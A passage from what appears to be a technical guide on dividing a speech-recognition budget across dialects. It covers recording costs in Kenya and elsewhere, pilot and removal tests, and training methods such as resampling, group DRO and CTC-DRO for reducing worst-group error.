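Recording in proportion to population produces a corpus that resembles the country, which is useful when the team doesn't know what others will do with it. It also suits a test set meant to estimate average error, as in *Voice of India*, which sampled regions by population. It is weaker for training. In the table, its average error is no lower than that of equal shares, and its worst-group error is two and a half times as high.

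An equal split gives each dialect the same weight, however many people speak it. Keren and colleagues applied this rule to languages, aiming for ten hours in each. If the dialects are equally hard to learn, equal shares also give the lowest error on the worst-recognized dialect. They also suit test sets meant for comparing groups, because a small group needs as many speakers as a large one for an equally reliable error rate. The team can still get a national average by weighting each group's result by its share of users.

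Recording more speech from the worst-served group is meant to reduce the highest error. It differs from equal shares only when the dialects are unequally hard. Suppose the minority dialect needs twice as many hours to reach the same error (σ² = 720). Equal shares then leave errors of 8 points for the majority and 16 for the minority. Giving the majority 30 hours and the minority 60 brings both to 12. The worst-group error falls by four points, but the average rises from 9.6 to 12. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much errors harm each group. It may be justified if the minority has no staffed phone line to fall back on, and hard to justify if most of the minority's extra error comes from bad recordings, which the team could fix more cheaply.

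These rules can be combined. A reasonable default for a public service is to guarantee every dialect a minimum number of hours, then divide the rest according to measured errors.

### What an hour of speech costs

Few collection projects publish what they paid. Wanzare and colleagues do, for the Kenyan collection of about 3,000 hours, converting at roughly 130 shillings (Ksh) to the dollar:

| Work | Payment |
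|---|---|
| Speaking, per validated hour | Ksh 2,000 ($16) |
| Transcribing, per hour | Ksh 5,000 ($38) |
| Reviewing transcripts, per hour | Ksh 3,500 ($27) |
| Writing or translating a sentence to be read | Ksh 10 ($0.08) |
| Recruiting one Maasai or Somali speaker who completes an hour | Ksh 700 (about $5) |

The transcribers were probably paid per hour of audio rather than per hour of work, since $38 for an hour's work would be very high pay for the region. If the reviewers were also paid per hour of audio, an hour of transcribed spontaneous speech cost Ksh 10,500, or about $81, in direct payments.

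Read speech was not necessarily cheaper. Wanzare and colleagues found that an hour of validated speech took 800 to 1,000 sentences. If people write or translate sentences for the corpus and only one person reads each, the text alone costs Ksh 8,000 to 10,000 per hour, more than transcription. Reading saves money when suitable text already exists or when several people read the same sentences. In Nigeria, CLEAR Global let up to three people record each prompt, partly because it had found only about 1,500 usable sentences in Shuwa Arabic (*Designing your project*). Three readers per sentence would cut the Kenyan text cost to about Ksh 3,000 per hour, but the corpus would contain fewer different words.

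Direct payments are only part of the total cost. According to Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages*, a $2.2 million Gates Foundation grant supported African Next Voices, which recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The grant comes to about $244 per hour, and the full cost may be higher if there were other funders.

Transcription can cost much more in languages that few people write. Diarra and colleagues put the price for US English at $90 to $180 per hour of audio. Their Bambara transcribers needed 30 to 36 hours of work per hour of audio, which would cost $90 to $108 even at an illustrative wage of $3 an hour. An earlier Bambara project took about 60 hours of work per hour of audio. For languages with no writing system, a trained linguist may need 30 to 120 hours.

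Many projects record far more than they transcribe. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* reports over 11,000 hours of recordings in the WAXAL collection, but only about 1,250 hours transcribed for speech recognition. When transcription is the main expense, a team can record widely and apply its allocation rule to the transcription budget. This only works if the team notes each speaker's dialect when recording.

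Some of the budget also goes to speech that never enters the corpus. In the Kenyan project, reviewers rejected about 1.5% to 5% of read recordings and 6% to 17% of spontaneous ones, depending on the language. Banga and colleagues kept about 67% of the audio they recorded in India, so each hour that passed their checks took an hour and a half of recording. They put each transcript through five rounds of correction, then select a corpus from a pool about ten times its size. With 1,000 hours of training data in each case, this procedure lowered error by a relative 10% to 39% compared with a single round of transcription and almost no selection. Increasing the carefully processed data from 1,000 to about 3,500 hours lowered error by 11% to 14% on one test of spontaneous speech and 21% to 25% on a group of tests of mostly read speech.

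In some languages, careful checking thus helped as much as several times more data. But the comparison held the hours of data constant rather than the budget. Five rounds of correction and a large surplus of recordings cost far more than one round, so a team with a fixed budget might do better with more hours and fewer checks.

### What an extra speaker costs

Recording more speakers in the same number of hours usually lowers the error on unfamiliar voices, and the Kenyan payments allow a rough estimate of the cost per speaker. The project paid Ksh 700 per participant for recruitment and Ksh 200 for refreshments. A field worker's day away from home cost about Ksh 8,000 to 12,000 for accommodation, a venue, phone credit and one meal. If 20 people come that day, each speaker costs Ksh 1,300 to 1,500 before transport.

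Ten hours from ten speakers would then cost Ksh 118,000 to 120,000. Twenty speakers recording half an hour each would cost 11% to 13% more, and forty recording 15 minutes each would cost about a third more. Going from ten speakers to twenty looks like good value, given how much a few more speakers helped in the English experiments. Forty is harder to justify unless the extra people speak another dialect.

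Speakers of a scattered dialect cost more to reach. If only five people come each day, the cost per speaker rises to Ksh 2,500 to 3,300, again without transport. The allocation formula can take this into account. If an hour from group *g* costs *c*_g, the lowest average error for a fixed sum of money comes from hours proportional to

(*s*_g/*c*_g)^(1/(*p*+1)).

In the 80/20 example with *p* = 1, suppose a minority hour costs twice as much as a majority hour and the budget would pay for 90 majority hours. The best split is then about 53 majority hours and 19 minority hours. The higher cost reduces the minority's share of the hours, but at 26% it is still larger than the minority's 20% share of the population.

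A plan for whom to record may also fail in the field. Wanzare and colleagues aimed for at least 15% of contributors in each of five age brackets, three of them starting at 40 or older, but only about 9% of contributors of known age were over 40. Some people were reluctant to give identity and phone numbers, others expected cash immediately, and the recording app did not work reliably on older, cheaper phones. Abraham, Goel and colleagues point out in *Crowdsourcing Speech Data for Low-Resource Languages from Low-Income Workers* that data collection platforms typically reach urban people familiar with digital technology, whose dialects often differ from those of low-income users. A team can fill its quotas for hours through such a platform without recording the target dialect, so it should budget separately for local recruiters.

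### Pilot, removal tests and targeted recording

A team that doesn't know which dialects are hard to recognise can spend part of its budget finding out. The first step is to list the varieties people speak and decide which to sample. For Swahili, *Corpus Development of Kiswahili Speech Recognition Test and Evaluation sets* describes doing this with linguists and building a test set for groups that recognisers are likely to serve badly. The team should build the test set before the training set so that it can keep test speakers out of the training data.

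The pilot then records a few hours of each variety, preferably from at least ten people in each. CLEAR Global's first projects, in Hausa, Kanuri and Shuwa Arabic, aimed to collect 50 to 100 hours per language across many dialects within 13 months, and asked speakers for their dialect, age, gender and education. Contributors who had recorded at least an hour, with 80% or more of it approved, could rate other people's recordings, and trusted linguists' ratings counted for more. CLEAR Global's *Creating a work plan for voice data collection* notes that the pilots needed extra time to write prompts, train people who were new to digital tools and check the recordings. A team should allow for that time in each new dialect.

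Next come removal tests like the Irish ones, run on the pilot recordings. Suppose three dialects have five hours each, and these are the results:

| Dialect | Share of users | WER with all dialects | WER without this dialect | Increase × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 60% | 30% | 33% | 1.8 |
| Hills | 25% | 36% | 48% | 3.0 |
| Islands | 15% | 42% | 53% | 1.7 |

Error rises little for coast speakers without their own recordings, probably because the other dialects resemble theirs. The hills have the largest increase in error after weighting by number of users, so a team that wants the lowest average error would record there next. A team concerned with the worst-served group would record on the islands.

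A removal test measures how much all five hours contribute, but the team needs to know how much another five would add. Halving the recordings of one dialect while keeping all of the others gives a closer estimate. If the islands' WER is only slightly higher with 2.5 hours than with five, more island speech may not help, and the remaining error probably comes from something else, such as noise or inconsistent spelling. Each test should run several times with different random seeds.

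Fitting the error formula to a small pilot and extrapolating is riskier. Rolf and colleagues tried this with book reviews in two genres. They fitted the formula to a pilot of 2,500 reviews per genre and used it to choose the split of a new dataset that would lower the worst-group error. On average, the chosen splits did better than equal or proportional ones without raising the overall error. But across ten different pilots, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% when the new dataset was eight times the pilot's size. The range was much narrower, up to 4%, when the new dataset was the same size as the pilot.

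Spending the money in stages is safer. With 90 hours, a team could record 15 for the pilot, test, use the results to choose the next 25, and test again before committing the rest. Each stage should be small enough to leave money for correcting a wrong guess. But returning to a district requires another round of travel and recruitment, so two or three stages are probably enough.

### Getting more from existing recordings

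Changing how a model learns from existing recordings requires computing time rather than fieldwork. The simplest method is resampling, which trains the model on recordings of rare groups more often than their share of the data would dictate. Reweighting has a similar effect by counting errors on those recordings more heavily.

*GigaAM Multilingual* (2026) compares three ways of sampling the data for a recogniser whose languages include English, Kazakh, Kyrgyz and Uzbek. Using the data in its natural proportions gave the lowest WER on English, the largest language, but significantly higher errors on the other three. Sampling the languages equally substantially improved those three and made English only marginally worse. Balancing the kinds of speech within each language as well helped Kazakh and Kyrgyz most, especially on spontaneous speech, because it kept large amounts of synthetic audio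 from dominating.

For Chinese, *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026) reports that sampling rare dialects more often lowered overall CER by 16.3% in relative terms, while results on standard Mandarin got worse by about 0.2%. The model's subword vocabulary also differs from its predecessor's, so the sampling may not account for all of the gain.

Weights can reflect the quality of a recording as well as its group. In *QuaSR*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) weight each recording by how reliable its sound and transcript are and by how well the model is learning from it. For languages of Vanuatu, fine-tuning with these weights did better than ordinary fine-tuning. Such weighting is useful for old archives, where a team can't record the speakers again.

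Resampling, however, repeats the same voices. If the minority dialect has three speakers, training on their recordings ten times as often may teach the model their individual habits. Rolf and colleagues point out that heavy weights on a tiny group produce unstable estimates. In their experiments, reweighting helped most when one group had very little data, and helped less when the data was already well divided. Dividing the data well improved results more than reweighting did.

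### Training for the worst-served group

A more direct method is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains the model to lower the error of whichever group is currently worst. It gives more weight to groups with high training loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) as training proceeds. The method works poorly for speech if the losses are not comparable across groups. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) shows this for the loss commonly used to fine-tune XLS-R and MMS, which tends to be higher for longer recordings. In its experiments, Spanish received a large weight because it had many long recordings, although it was among the best-recognised languages. The weight on one group can also grow until the model almost stops learning from the others.

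Their version, CTC-DRO, compares the groups on batches of about the same total length. It also slows the growth of weights that are already large. The usual method multiplies a group's weight *w* by exp(η*L*), where *L* is the group's loss and η sets the speed of change. CTC-DRO multiplies it by exp(η*L*/(*w* + α)), where α is a constant. Both methods then rescale the weights to sum to one.

Bartelds and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of six languages, with one hour of speech per language or with all the data available. Each cell gives the CER of the worst language, then the average:

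| Model and data | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMS, set 1, one hour each | 60.8%, 23.4% | 86.6%, 30.5% | 56.8%, 22.9% |
| MMS, set 2, one hour each | 49.4%, 15.8% | 55.5%, 20.7% | 44.4%, 15.0% |
| MMS, set 2, all data | 66.9%, 19.5% | 105.4%, 38.8% | 48.1%, 16.4% |
| XLS-R, set 3, one hour each | 33.2%, 17.0% | 38.0%, 25.1% | 32.2%, 17.7% |
| MMS, set 5, one hour each | 90.0%, 26.0% | 62.2%, 29.2% | 57.5%, 24.3% |

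In 14 comparisons, group DRO raised the average CER every time and made the worst language worse in seven. CTC-DRO improved the worst language in all 14 and the average in 13. Its largest improvement was 47.1%, but the worst language, Cantonese, still had a CER of 51.4%, which is far too high for any service.

The second and third rows are also relevant to dividing a budget. Under ordinary training, using all the data in unequal amounts raised the CER on Cantonese from 49.4% to 66.9% and the average from 15.8% to 19.5%. The extra, badly balanced hours made the recogniser worse, but CTC-DRO recovered most of the loss without new recording.

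These groups are whole languages. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (Swain, Maji and colleagues, 2025) studies accents of one language, fine-tuning models on English conversations in 26 accents. Group DRO had a higher average WER than ordinary fine-tuning on all five sizes of Whisper (33.3% against 26.7% on the large version, for example), but a much lower one on the medium version of SeamlessM4T (26.8% against 40.5%).

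Combining ordinary fine-tuning with group DRO and two other methods gave the lowest average error on every size of Whisper, including 24.1% on the large version. But the gap between the best- and worst-recognized accents grew in four of the five sizes, from 47.9 points to 59.8 in one. A team that adopts such a method for fairness should therefore check the worst-group error as well as the average.

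All these methods need a group label for each recording, which many corpora lack. Clustering is one way round this. Meta cut public Facebook videos in English into ten-second pieces and automatically grouped those that sounded alike, without any information about the speakers. During training, it gave the recogniser each piece's cluster number, sometimes replacing it with "unknown" so that the model could work without it. WER fell by a relative 10% overall, with the largest gains for accents. Meta also found that people's location and ethnicity were poor guides to how they spoke.

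Lin and colleagues note that clusters can also serve as the groups in reweighting and worst-group training. A cluster might represent a noisy microphone instead of a dialect, so someone who knows the varieties should listen to a sample from each cluster. Clustering can find only varieties that are already in the recordings. Meta's large collection already contained many accents, but a low-resource corpus from one town may contain no speech from the dialect the team is worried about.
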